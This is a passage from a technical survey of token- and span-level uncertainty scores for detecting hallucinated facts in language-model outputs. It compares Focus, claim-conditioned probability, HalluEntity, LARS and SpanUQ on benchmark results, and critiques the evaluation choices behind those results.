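Zhang and colleagues tested Focus on 238 Wikipedia-style biographies written by GPT-3, whose 1,908 sentences people had labelled as accurate or inaccurate. Their main measure for sentences was AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, and recall is the share of inaccurate sentences that get flagged. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A random score gets an AUPRC equal to the share of inaccurate sentences. Swapping the two classes gives an AUPRC for finding accurate sentences. For whole passages, they measured the correlation between the score and human judgements.

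The table adds the parts of Focus one at a time, with LLaMA-30B as the scoring model.

| Score | AUPRC, false sentences | AUPRC, true sentences | Correlation, passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of hᵢ over all tokens | 0.821 | 0.472 | 0.510 |
| Keywords only | 0.830 | 0.458 | 0.561 |
| With uncertainty from earlier keywords | 0.867 | 0.549 | 0.591 |
| With type labels | 0.889 | 0.651 | 0.768 |
| With IDF (full Focus) | 0.898 | 0.657 | 0.772 |

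The full method achieved a higher correlation than GPT-3's own mean surprisal (0.570) and the best version of SelfCheckGPT (0.691), which compares a passage with further samples from the same model. This was a strong result in 2023 for a method that needs no further samples.

Selecting keywords contributed little of it. The filter raised the AUPRC for false sentences with all 22 scoring models that Zhang and colleagues tried, but only by 0.005 to 0.025. Type labels account for about two thirds of the total gain in correlation with LLaMA-30B. They also come from the tagger, so word type helped more by correcting the probabilities than by deciding which tokens count. (The parts went in one at a time in a fixed order, and a different order might divide the credit differently.)

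The filter can also discard the tokens that contain the error. On FRANK, a set of news summaries by smaller models, many mistakes are in verbs, pronouns and prepositions. Scoring only keywords worked worse there than scoring all tokens, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the filter for that dataset and used surprisal alone.

The choice of scoring model mattered far more than the filter. Full Focus had a correlation of 0.77 when LLaMA-30B was the scoring model, 0.31 with OPT-30B and −0.08 with OPT-125M. Wrong type labels from the tagger also distort the scoring model's output. Zhang and colleagues mention a television drama, "The Great Ambition", that spaCy could label as an organization.

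### Comparing alternatives that keep or change the meaning

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) changes what a token's probability measures. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) point out that a token's probability combines uncertainty about which claim to make next, which words to use, and which fact is true. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error.

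To separate them, CCP takes the ten likeliest words at a position and puts each in place of the word the model wrote. An implication model, like the one in semantic entropy, compares each new version of the claim with the original. If the new version implies the original, the two words share a meaning. If it contradicts the original, the word states a rival fact of the same kind. If it does neither, the word would have started a different kind of claim, and CCP ignores it:

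CCP = (total probability of words that keep the meaning) / (total probability of words that keep or contradict it)

In an invented example, a model writes that someone studied "painting", with a probability of 0.3. The alternatives are "art" with 0.2, which counts as having the same meaning, "acting" with 0.1, and a year with 0.4. CCP leaves out the year and divides the total for "painting" and "art" (0.5) by the total for all three subjects (0.6). The result is 0.83, so the surprisal falls from 1.20 to 0.18. The same calculation solves the "Britain" or "UK" problem.

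CCP also filters by word type. Fadeeva and colleagues identify function words with a stop-word list from NLTK, a language-processing library, and give each one a CCP value of 1. A claim's score is 1 minus the product of its words' CCP values, so function words don't affect it. With Vicuna 13B, removing this rule lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.63. Applying the same rule to the ordinary probability of the claim changed the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.59. Fadeeva and colleagues describe this second change as a slight improvement, but their table shows a slight loss. Both differences are within the reported margins of error.

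The main test used biographies of 100 famous people. GPT-4 split them into short claims, and FactScore, an automatic tool that consults Wikipedia, marked each claim as supported or not. Each model scored text it had written.

| Model | Best other score, AUROC | CCP, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Jais 13B | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.54 | 0.58 |

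CCP also led in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, though by only 0.01 in two of the four tests. On 100 of Vicuna's English claims that people checked by hand, CCP scored 0.78 and FactScore, which looks facts up, scored 0.72. The sample had only about 30 false claims, so the difference is too uncertain to show that CCP is better. Excluding the time to extract the claims, the comparisons added 8% to the running time, or 3% with a smaller implication model that worked equally well.

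### HalluEntity: scoring each entity separately

Most tests give one score to a whole answer or sentence, so they can't show whether a method finds the words that are wrong. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built the HalluEntity dataset to test this. It contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 entities, 15% of which are false. An entity is any unit of meaning, so "March 9, 1941" is one entity and "on" is another.

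The labels come from short facts that earlier researchers had checked against Wikipedia. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is right and the place is wrong, so only "Ramos Mejia" counts as false. Neutral words such as "he" and "on" always count as true. GPT-4o transferred the labels from facts to entities, and Yeh and colleagues checked and corrected the results.

They then had 17 language models read the biographies and computed five scores for each token. An entity's score is the mean of its tokens' scores. "Likelihood" is plain surprisal, and SAR is surprisal multiplied by TokenSAR's relevance. The table shows the results with Llama3-8B. Its last two columns use the cut-off that best balances precision and recall for each score.

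| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Plain surprisal does about as well here as a random score, which would have an AUPRC of 0.15. Focus does much better, but at its best cut-off it flags about 4,800 entities, of which only about 1,850 are false, and misses about 960 other false entities. Yeh and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the labels, so results in ordinary use would probably be worse. All the scores also did badly on biographies with few errors.

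The ranking holds across all 17 scoring models. AUROC ranges from 0.54 to 0.62 for likelihood, 0.65 to 0.71 for SAR and 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus. Larger models are seldom better. The main exception is Gemma 2, where increasing the size from 9 to 27 billion parameters raises the AUPRC of Focus from 0.28 to 0.40.

Some of Focus's lead comes from the dataset always counting neutral words as true, since Focus always gives function words a score of 0. Yeh and colleagues' word-type statistics allow a rough estimate of how much this helps. Nouns, proper nouns and numbers make up 40% of all words and about 60% of the words in false entities. Scoring these words 1 and the rest 0 would give an AUROC of about 0.62, counted over words, without using any probabilities. Likelihood reaches only 0.57 with Llama3-8B. Comparing the scores only on nouns, proper nouns and numbers would better show how well each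 one detects errors.

The test is also harder for CCP than the original one. The formula in Yeh and colleagues' paper has no special rule for function words, and it compares alternatives using the preceding context. In Fadeeva and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC was 0.59 when the context included everything earlier in the sentence and 0.66 when it included only the earlier words of the same claim. At its best cut-off on HalluEntity, CCP flags every entity. Yeh and colleagues' formula for Focus also differs from the original, as it includes the rarity correction but no type labels.

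None of the 17 scoring models wrote the biographies, so HalluEntity measures how surprising ChatGPT's words are to other models rather than how unsure ChatGPT was when it wrote them. An unusual phrase can have a high surprisal just because the scoring model would have worded it differently. Fadeeva and colleagues had already argued that this mismatch biases the results of such tests, so they had each model score its own text. But scoring with a second model is a realistic option when a company doesn't release its model's probabilities.

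Focus had no such lead when models scored their own outputs. In the RAUQ experiments by Vazhentsev and colleagues, the average PRR over four base models was 0.357 for perplexity, 0.317 for Focus and 0.285 for CCP. These experiments also scored whole outputs instead of entities, so the use of models' own outputs is only one possible reason for the reversal.

### Why SAR misses invented names and Focus flags true ones

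Yeh and colleagues sorted the mistakes by word type and by position in the sentence. For most types, SAR raises the fewest false alarms and misses the most errors, particularly among named entities. One biography mentions "Santa Cruz" twice. Deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" from the second mention leaves a text very similar to the original, so SAR gives both tokens little relevance and the name gets a low uncertainty score, however low its probability was. Weighting whole phrases, as MARS does, would treat the name as one unit, but the repetition would still lower its weight.

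Averaging over an entity's tokens makes the problem worse for every score. If "Santa" has a surprisal of 3.0 and "Cruz" has 0.1, the mean is 1.55, and averaging can lower the score of a longer name even more. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) instead gives each span the score of its most uncertain token when it computes baselines from entropy and perplexity. HalluEntity's main comparison doesn't include scores computed this way, so how much averaging hurts its results is unknown.

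Focus catches most false names but also flags true ones, such as "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". This happens because the keyword filter keeps all of these names, and both parts of hᵢ are high wherever many names would fit. Focus raises few false alarms on verbs and adverbs but misses many errors, since the filter usually gives these words a score of 0.

A word's position also matters, since only 9% of the first six words in a sentence are in false entities, compared with 36% of the last six. Surprisal, however, is highest at the start of a sentence and falls as the sentence continues. Focus corrects this by passing uncertainty forward, and it misses fewer errors toward the end of sentences. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, it links a false detail at the end of a sentence to an earlier false statement about a Ukrainian club. But its false alarms also increase toward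 the end, as expected, because the score builds up with each keyword whether or not the text is true.

### Importance and error are different properties

A tagger labels a birthplace the same way whether it is right or wrong. The label shows that an error there would matter, but not whether there is one. *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (2024) relies on this when it trains a model to find critical tokens, which are mostly names and numbers. The training answers can be right or wrong, because a token is equally critical in both cases.

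A weighted score still relies on surprisal for evidence of error, but important words tend to be surprising even when they are right. *SH2* (2024) found that function words were less concentrated among the least probable tokens in a set of texts. For example, many names could follow "was born in", whereas few words could follow "was born". Moving weight from function words to names will therefore often raise the scores of both right and wrong answers. The ranking improves only if wrong names are more surprising than right ones. HalluEntity suggests that this difference is small, at least when another model does the scoring.

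Some newer methods use word type only to choose which parts of an answer to check. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tags the named entities in an answer, asks a language model a separate question about each one, and checks whether the replies match the original text. A probability test then rechecks the facts that pass. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) instead looks for better evidence inside the model. It describes an internal signal in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that is high for names and numbers and close to zero for function words, so its size helps to locate facts. Abnormal spikes in the signal are more frequent at false tokens and may help to identify errors.

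Explicit fact-checking has outperformed Focus on HalluEntity. The strongest version of *Enoki* (2026), which uses the open model GPT-OSS-120B to extract facts and then verifies them, has an AUROC of 0.797 and an AUPRC of 0.551. Focus with Llama3-8B has a slightly lower AUROC, 0.784, but a much lower AUPRC, 0.404. A method can raise its AUROC by ranking the many function words below false names, which is easy. AUPRC depends more on telling false names from true ones.

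## Learning the scoring function from labelled answers

Word type helps show which words matter, but not whether they are right. A network trained on answers already marked right or wrong can learn both at once. LARS, a network of this kind, takes the question, the answer and the token probabilities and returns one number, without producing relevance weights.

### The case against hand-made weights

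Yaldiz and colleagues object to the weighted score itself, as well as to particular relevance judges. Their "might be" example about the Burj Khalifa showed that no weight can use the meaning of a hedge. They also argue that making the weights sum to 1, which TokenSAR does by division and MARS by a softmax, may limit how good a score can be.

Their second objection is that the same probability can mean different things for different kinds of answer. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer TriviaQA questions and grouped the results by type of answer. The model was about as accurate on dates as on people's names, but it gave date tokens higher probabilities.

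An invented example shows why relevance weights can't correct this. Suppose every answer is one token long and half the answers of each type are right. Right dates have a probability of 0.9 and wrong dates 0.7, while right names have 0.6 and wrong names 0.3. Probability separates right from wrong perfectly within each type. The AUROC over both types together is only 0.75, because a wrong date (surprisal 0.36) looks more certain than a right name (0.51). The only token in an answer always has a weight of 1, so relevance weighting can't change this order.

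The third objection is that TokenSAR needs a sentence-similarity model and MARS needs an answer-checking model, and many languages have no good ones.

These are fair objections, but not all of them require a neural network. Someone could keep the hand-made weights and rescale the probabilities of dates and names separately, much as Focus rescales those of rare tokens. Yaldiz and colleagues did not test this simple correction, so their results don't show how much of the problem it would solve.

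### How LARS computes a score

LARS is built on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. RoBERTa was designed to read text, so the main difficulty is how to give it a probability, which is a single number, alongside tokens that it represents as long vectors. The method goes through these steps:

1. Let the language model answer the question, and keep the probability pᵢ of each token.
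2. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into k ranges. The boundaries are quantiles of the training data, so each range holds an equal share of the training tokens.
3. Turn each range into a vector of length d, the size of RoBERTa's token vectors. For the r-th range, positions (r − 1)d/k to rd/k are 1 and all others are 0. A fixed divisor then scales the vector to a size similar to that of the token vectors.
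4. Line up the input: the question, the first answer token, the vector for its probability, the second answer token, the vector for its probability, and so on.
5. Run RoBERTa over this sequence. An added output layer returns one number, o, which is higher when the answer looks more likely to be right.
6. Use −o as the uncertainty score.

Yaldiz and colleagues call the vectors in step 3 "few-hot". With d = 768 and k = 8, the setting that generally worked best, each vector has 96 ones. Quantile boundaries make the ranges narrower where probabilities are more common. If half the training tokens had a probability above 0.95, four of the eight ranges would lie above 0.95.

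The vectors for different ranges share no positions, so each is equally far from all the others. The encoding therefore doesn't show that the seventh range is closer to the eighth than to the first, and the network has to learn the order from examples. It could also learn that a middling probability is a bad sign in a date but normal in a name.

Training uses binary cross-entropy. Write g = 1 for a right answer and g = 0 for a wrong one, and let σ(o) = 1/(1 + e^(−o)) be the network's estimate that the answer is right. The loss is

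−g ln σ(o) − (1 − g) ln(1 − σ(o))

If o is 2, the estimate is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 when the answer is right and 2.13 when it is wrong. Training adjusts all of RoBERTa to reduce this loss but leaves the probability vectors fixed.

Yaldiz and colleagues took about 13,000 training questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and collected six answers per question from the language model under test. Removing duplicates left about 60,000 question–answer pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo compared each answer with the reference and marked it right or wrong, and a person who checked its marks agreed with 96% of them. Labelling took about 30 GPU-hours for each pair of dataset and language model, and training took about 4.

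LARS needs only one pass of a small model to score each answer. But it produces no weights, so nobody can see which word caused a high score. Yaldiz and colleagues list this loss of interpretability as a limitation. They also note that RoBERTa can read only short inputs. Its limit is about 512 positions and each answer token takes two, so a question of 100 tokens leaves room for an answer of about 200. Adding the probability vector to the token's own vector would save the extra position, but this version ranked answers less well.

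### Results on trivia and arithmetic

Yaldiz and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five. For these results, they trained each version of LARS on answers from the model it was tested on, using questions from the same dataset. Degree matrix measures how much five sampled answers agree in meaning.

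| Score | Answers needed | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized score | 1 | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.599 |
| Semantic entropy, equal weights | 5 | 0.798 | 0.728 | 0.577 |
| Degree matrix | 5 | 0.813 | 0.737 | 0.599 |
| LARS | 1 | 0.846 | 0.788 | 0.742 |
| Semantic entropy with LARS | 5 | 0.851 | 0.782 | 0.686 |

These gains are far larger than any that hand-made weights achieved in their own tests. LARS with one answer beats semantic entropy with five on all three datasets. Once LARS has scored the most likely answer, sampling more answers barely improves the ranking on TriviaQA and worsens it on GSM8K, the school mathematics set.

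The comparison is uneven because LARS was trained on tens of thousands of labelled answers and the other scores in the table were trained on none. SAPLMA, which trains a small classifier on the language model's internal activations, is a fairer comparison because Yaldiz and colleagues gave it the same amount of labelled data as LARS. It averaged 0.735 on TriviaQA and 0.676 on Natural Questions, so labels alone don't explain LARS's result.

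LARS still beat the best hand-made score on TriviaQA when trained on answers to only 1,000 labelled questions, the number CSL uses to choose its heads. It kept improving as the training set grew.

Yaldiz and colleagues ran each experiment once, but chance can't account for a gain of 0.15 on about 9,000 TriviaQA test questions. A more serious problem is that the baselines, like those in the MARS experiments, don't include the undivided probability of the whole answer.

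### Uncertainty score or judge of answers

A network that takes the question and the answer as input might estimate from the text alone how plausible the answer is, without using the language model's probabilities. The training loss does not prevent this, because any clue that predicts correctness can lower it. If the network encodes enough knowledge, it would not need the probabilities.

Yaldiz and colleagues removed parts of the input to see what each part contributed. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, using one answer per question.

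| Input to the score | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, equal weights, no training | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Probabilities only, trained | 0.721 | 0.372 |
| Question and answer text only, trained | 0.750 | 0.581 |
| Answer text and probabilities, trained | 0.832 | 0.720 |
| Question, answer text and probabilities (LARS) | 0.851 | 0.760 |

The text-only network takes no probabilities as input, yet it beats the length-normalized score by 0.053 and comes within 0.001 of MARS, so it must be using something other than the language model's uncertainty. It may detect hedges and refusals, or have stored some of the facts. It may also have learned which topics the language model tends to get wrong. Using topic in this way would raise AUROC because the right and wrong answers being compared usually come from different questions, as in the example by Zhou and colleagues.

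Yaldiz and colleagues argue that LARS does not depend on factual knowledge of its own, since the text-only version performs poorly. Its score is poor compared with 0.851, but it is still halfway between guessing and a perfect score, which is a lot for a network with no access to the model's confidence.

Adding the probabilities to the text raises AUROC by 0.101, but they are of little use on their own. A network trained on the probabilities alone improved AUROC only slightly over a plain average and had a lower PRR. So most of their value comes from knowing which word each probability belongs to. Yaldiz and colleagues found further support for this when they gave a simple network the list of probabilities and a single vector summarizing the text, and the AUROC was only 0.666. LARS seems to learn something like relevance weighting inside the network, although nobody can read the weights.

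Removing the question lowers performance by just 0.019. This is only limited evidence against the judge interpretation. It should be hard to judge an answer without its question, but the prompt asked for one-sentence answers, and a sentence such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" contains most of its question. The test would be more informative if the answers were bare names and dates.

Another experiment trained LARS on labels from Llama-3-70B, which judged Llama-3-8B's answers without seeing the reference answers. On TriviaQA, the labels had an AUROC of 0.746, while LARS trained on them reached 0.837. When Llama-3-8B judged its own answers, the figures were 0.635 and 0.809. LARS can outperform the labels it was trained on because it also uses the token probabilities, and because errors in individual labels partly cancel over many examples. This suggests that LARS learns general patterns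 as well as facts. However, with Llama-3-8B's own labels, its AUROC is only 0.010 higher than that of MARS on the same model.

LARS is therefore best described as a correctness predictor that uses the model's uncertainty as one of its inputs. The difference between predicting correctness and measuring uncertainty may not matter for software that has to decide whether to show an answer. It does matter when the questions change, because a network that has memorized facts or difficult topics will lose that advantage on unfamiliar material. The published experiments don't test LARS by changing an answer's probabilities while keeping its text fixed, or by having it rank several answers to the same question. Both tests would help show whether its performance comes from memorization or from the model's uncertainty.

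### Other models, questions and languages

LARS performs only slightly worse on a language model it wasn't trained on. Yaldiz and colleagues trained it on answers from one of their five models and tested it on answers from another. Over the 20 possible pairings on TriviaQA, the average AUROC was 0.822, compared with 0.853 when the training and test answers came from the same model. On Natural Questions, it fell from 0.794 to 0.750. In every pairing LARS still beat the best hand-made score. A company could therefore keep using LARS after changing its language model, though retraining would help. This result doesn't show what LARS has learned, since a scoring function that used only the text would also transfer between models.

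The method's performance drops more when the questions change. In the table, the averages for TriviaQA and Natural Questions cover four models, and those for the other two datasets cover all five.

| Test questions | Length-normalized score | LARS trained on the same dataset | LARS trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.699 | 0.847 | 0.790 (Natural Questions) |
| Natural Questions | 0.663 | 0.783 | 0.748 (TriviaQA) |
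| Web Questions | 0.632 | not tested | 0.703 (both trivia sets) |
| GSM8K | 0.599 | 0.742 | 0.626 (both trivia sets) |

When trained on one trivia set and tested on the other, LARS keeps about 60 to 70% of its gain over equal weights. It also stays clearly ahead on Web Questions. But after training on trivia, it keeps only about a fifth of its gain on arithmetic. Yaldiz and colleagues suggest that LARS has adapted to answers made of names, while GSM8K answers are numbers. They write that it still beats the other scoring functions on GSM8K for every model except Llama-3-8B, but in their table it is also slightly below TokenSAR for Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B. The two methods have the same average there, 0.626, although TokenSAR needs no labels.

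AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers, but software also needs a cut-off. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose cut-offs on 500 questions to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They averaged the gap between target and result over all targets from 0 to 100%. For LARS with GPT-4o-mini, the average gap was 4.8 percentage points when the cut-offs came from other TriviaQA questions, 12.5 when they came from Natural Questions and 28.9 when they came from GSM8K. For the length-normalized score, it never exceeded 5.5. With Llama-3-8B, the two methods were much closer, at 13.0 and 10.3 points for cut-offs from GSM8K. A learned score can therefore rank answers well and still flag far too many or too few of them in a new setting.

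For the language test, Yaldiz and colleagues machine-translated TriviaQA into Turkish, German and Spanish, had Llama-3-8B answer in each language, and prepared training data for LARS in the same way. The AUROCs below are for one answer per question.

| Language | Length-normalized score | LARS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.748 | 0.872 | 0.124 |
| Turkish | 0.714 | 0.831 | 0.117 |
| German | 0.727 | 0.843 | 0.116 |
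| Spanish | 0.704 | 0.852 | 0.148 |

The gain persists after translation, even though the underlying RoBERTa was trained mainly on English text. The complaint about English tools holds for MARS, whose lead over equal weights drops from 0.051 in English to between 0.006 and 0.024 in the other languages. TokenSAR's lead, however, stays between 0.033 and 0.057. The experiment includes only languages with plenty of text and software, while the argument was strongest for languages with little of either.

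### Giving the network more than probabilities

Later methods still train the scoring function but change its inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) extends LARS to questions about images, where the model also receives a retrieved text passage. The method, LeMUQ, keeps the answer fixed and recomputes its token probabilities without the image, without the passage, and with neither. Each answer token therefore has four probability codes instead of one.

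Suppose a model names the Canary Islands as a bird's habitat. If the probability of "Canary" hardly changes when the image is removed, the model may not have used the image. The network can learn when this means the answer is more likely to be wrong. The average AUROC was 0.88, and the average improvement was 3.8%. The gains mostly held with other retrieval systems and datasets, but Binz and colleagues report mixed results when the language model changed. One possible reason is that models differ in how much their token probabilities change when an image or passage is missing.

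*HARMONY* (2025), another method for models that take images and text, combines the model's hidden activations with the token-level uncertainties and reports significant gains over LARS. *Unconditional Truthfulness* trains a regression on attention, the current token's probability and the uncertainty already computed for earlier tokens. It learns how much of that earlier uncertainty to pass forward, whereas Focus and RAUQ use a fixed formula.

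The order of the tokens may also carry information that averaging discards. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a measure of variance inside the model at each token and trains a small transformer on the whole sequence of values. In its example, a model writes that Praia is a city in Portugal. The measure starts high, settles, then jumps at "Portugal", and averaging over the sentence would obscure that jump.

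Richer inputs don't guarantee that a learned score works on other datasets. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes, which are small networks that predict correctness from a model's hidden states or attention. On short-answer questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the middle layer had a PRR of 0.63 when trained and tested on the same dataset. The undivided probability of the answer, which needs no training, had a PRR of 0.57. Training the probe on one other question-answering dataset instead lowered its PRR to 0.26.

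Across two models and four kinds of shift, only one learned method ever beat the plain probability on short answers, by 0.59 to 0.57, and it combines a probe with the probability. Stacey and colleagues did not test LARS, which may perform better under shift because its inputs include token probabilities. Their results are still a good reason to add their baseline to the LARS experiments, which lack it.

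### Reading weights from a trained encoder

A network can also learn from labels which words matter, while the final score remains a readable weighted sum. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* uses correctness labels this way to train an encoder whose vector lengths serve as token weights.

The training data came from 3,160 questions in Natural Questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered each ten times, and a larger model compared the answers with the reference. The 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one supplied the training examples. Each example is a triplet of two right answers, a and b, and a wrong answer, c, all to the same question. With cos for the similarity of two answers' vectors, the loss is

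max(0, cos(a, c) − cos(a, b) + 0.2)

It reaches zero once the similarity between the two right answers exceeds the similarity between a and the wrong answer by at least 0.2.

"Paris is the capital of France" and "Madrid is the capital of France" share every word but one. To pull them apart, the encoder has to give "Paris" and "Madrid" more influence than the rest. It represents an answer by the average of its token vectors hᵢ, and each of these is a length times a direction:

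Σ hᵢ = Σ ‖hᵢ‖ × (hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖)

A token with a longer vector therefore pulls the average further toward itself, so the method uses the lengths to weight the language model's entropy at each position. Right and wrong answers can both have a clear peak in vector length at the word that matters, so the encoder indicates only relevance, and all the evidence of error comes from the language model. LARS does not separate relevance from evidence of error in this way.

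The wrong answers must come from the same question for the training to work well. In a related test that used the encoder to compare sampled answers, the AUROC was 0.759 when the wrong answer in each triplet came from the same question and 0.705 when it came from a different one. An encoder can tell answers to different questions apart by topic alone, so training on them does less to make it pick out the decisive word.

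The paper also checks directly whether the largest weight falls on the answer, which the CSL experiments did not do. The check used 232 right answers by Mistral-7B to TriviaQA questions, each containing the reference answer exactly once. The token with the largest weight was inside the reference answer in 72% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a random token. A random token is a weak baseline, since a rule such as "pick the first name that isn't in the question" would also do much better than 3.9%. The check covers only right answers, but an uncertainty score depends just as much on finding the decisive word in wrong ones.

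Better location moderately improved ranking. The table gives each dataset's AUROC, averaged over three models. The first three datasets contain questions about images.

| Dataset | Mean token entropy | With encoder weights |
|---|---|---|
| ADVQA | 0.608 | 0.636 |
| OKVQA | 0.594 | 0.641 |
| VizWiz | 0.645 | 0.668 |
| HotpotQA | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.769 |
| Web Questions | 0.589 | 0.655 |
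| Average | 0.640 | 0.678 |

None of the training data came from the tested models or datasets, so these gains were measured under the kind of transfer that weakened LARS. The prompts did not restrict the form of the answers, so the answers contain plenty of filler to down-weight.

The reweighting lowered AUROC on HotpotQA for all three models, by 0.016 to 0.055, although the paper describes it as a strict improvement. HotpotQA questions require several facts, so one untested explanation is that a model's uncertainty may appear at an intermediate fact. Weights that focus on the final name would then hide the useful signal.

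The same encoder was more useful for comparing answers than for weighting tokens. A score based on the similarity of 20 sampled answers averaged 0.759, compared with 0.678 for weighted entropy, though it requires generating many more answers. The main comparison includes no other relevance weights, so it doesn't show whether vector lengths work better than deletion or attention.

### Scoring spans instead of tokens

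MARS weights phrases because a single token rarely states a fact. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and drops token probabilities altogether. Its probe, which has about 25 million parameters, reads the language model's hidden states from three layers, marks each span of text that carries one piece of information, and predicts an uncertainty between 0 and 1 for it.

The training labels come from agreement between samples. For each prompt, the language model writes one main answer and 20 random ones. A judge model splits the main answer into claims and decides whether each random answer supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The label is

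u = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

If six answers support a claim, two contradict it and twelve don't mention it, u is 0.25. The probe learns to predict this number from the main answer alone, so after training it needs no further samples.

SpanUQ also produces a score for the whole answer, and here relevance weights return:

U = Σ wₖ uₖ

The method learns an importance value for each span, and a softmax turns these values into weights wₖ that sum to 1. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901, when the right year is 1903. The uncertainties are 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901". Equal weights would give a score of 0.34. If the learned weights were, say, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the score would be 0.53. Readers can trace this score back to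 the year, which they can't do with a LARS score.

For Qwen3-14B, SpanUQ had an AUROC of 0.939 on individual spans, compared with 0.603 for token entropy averaged over each span. Across five language models, SpanUQ ranged from 0.908 to 0.944 and token entropy from 0.569 to 0.603. These figures overstate the difference in detecting errors because the test labels come from the same 20-sample procedure as the training labels. The AUROC therefore measures how well the probe imitates that procedure.

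Checking against human judgement is more informative. Five people marked 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B as factually right or wrong, and 18.6% were wrong. Discarding the fifth of spans that SpanUQ rated most uncertain cut the error rate to 10.5%, while discarding the same share by token entropy cut it to 15.2%. SpanUQ had a PRR of 0.587, and token entropy had 0.254. A simpler probe that was given the true span boundaries had a PRR of 0.470. Much of SpanUQ's lead over token entropy therefore comes from using hidden states and labels rather than from its design.

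The importance weights have been tested less than the span scores. Zhang and colleagues added the probe's main components one at a time but did not compare learned weights with equal ones, so the gain from weighting spans by importance is unknown. Two of the additions improved the span scores but slightly worsened the agreement between the whole-answer score and its label.

SpanUQ also learns from labels that don't always match factual accuracy. If a model repeats the same false claim in all 20 samples, u is 0 and the probe learns to treat the claim as certain. Conversely, 22.3% of the spans with high labels were factually correct. Each language model also needs its own probe, because the probe uses hidden states, which differ in size and layout between models. LARS uses only text and probabilities, so one trained copy can score answers from many models, including those whose owners release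 token probabilities but not the model itself.

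## Whether the gains hold on other models and datasets

Tests by other groups give a better idea of how a method will perform elsewhere, because its inventors choose the models, prompts and baselines for its first tests. Yaldiz and colleagues compared LARS with TokenSAR and MARS, Lin and colleagues compared CSL with TokenSAR, and Vashurin and colleagues included TokenSAR in their LM-Polygraph benchmark. None of these groups had a reason to favor TokenSAR. The test of MARS is less independent, because largely the same people wrote the LARS and MARS papers.

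The table gives the average change from relevance weighting on short factual questions. Each test compares the weighted score with the length-normalized score, and two also compare it with the probability of the whole answer without length normalization.

| Test | Weights | Questions | Measure | Gain over length-normalized | Gain over undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaldiz and colleagues | TokenSAR | Three sets | AUROC | +0.030 | not tested |
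| Yaldiz and colleagues | MARS | Three sets | AUROC | +0.011 | not tested |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | TokenSAR in semantic entropy | Three sets | AUROC | +0.002 | not tested |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | MARS in semantic entropy | Three sets | AUROC | −0.001 | not tested |
| Lin and colleagues | TokenSAR | TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Lin and colleagues | TokenSAR | CoQA | AUROC | +0.003 | +0.022 |
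| Lin and colleagues | TokenSAR | Natural Questions | AUROC | +0.009 | +0.037 |
| Vashurin and colleagues | TokenSAR | TriviaQA | PRR | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Vashurin and colleagues | TokenSAR | CoQA | PRR | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The three datasets are TriviaQA, Natural Questions and Web Questions. The gains range from useful to slightly negative, depending on how wordy the answers are, whether the score groups answers by meaning, and which unweighted score is the baseline.

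### Gains on one-sentence answers

Yaldiz and colleagues told five instruction-tuned models to answer each question in one short, precise sentence. Such replies usually contain a name or date surrounded by filler, and relevance weights can reduce the filler's effect on the uncertainty score. The table shows AUROCs on TriviaQA, first for the single most likely answer and then for semantic entropy (SE) with five sampled answers.

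| Model | Equal weights | MARS | TokenSAR | SE, equal weights | SE, MARS | SE, TokenSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.697 | 0.751 | 0.747 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.796 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.748 | 0.799 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.722 | 0.745 | 0.747 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.813 |
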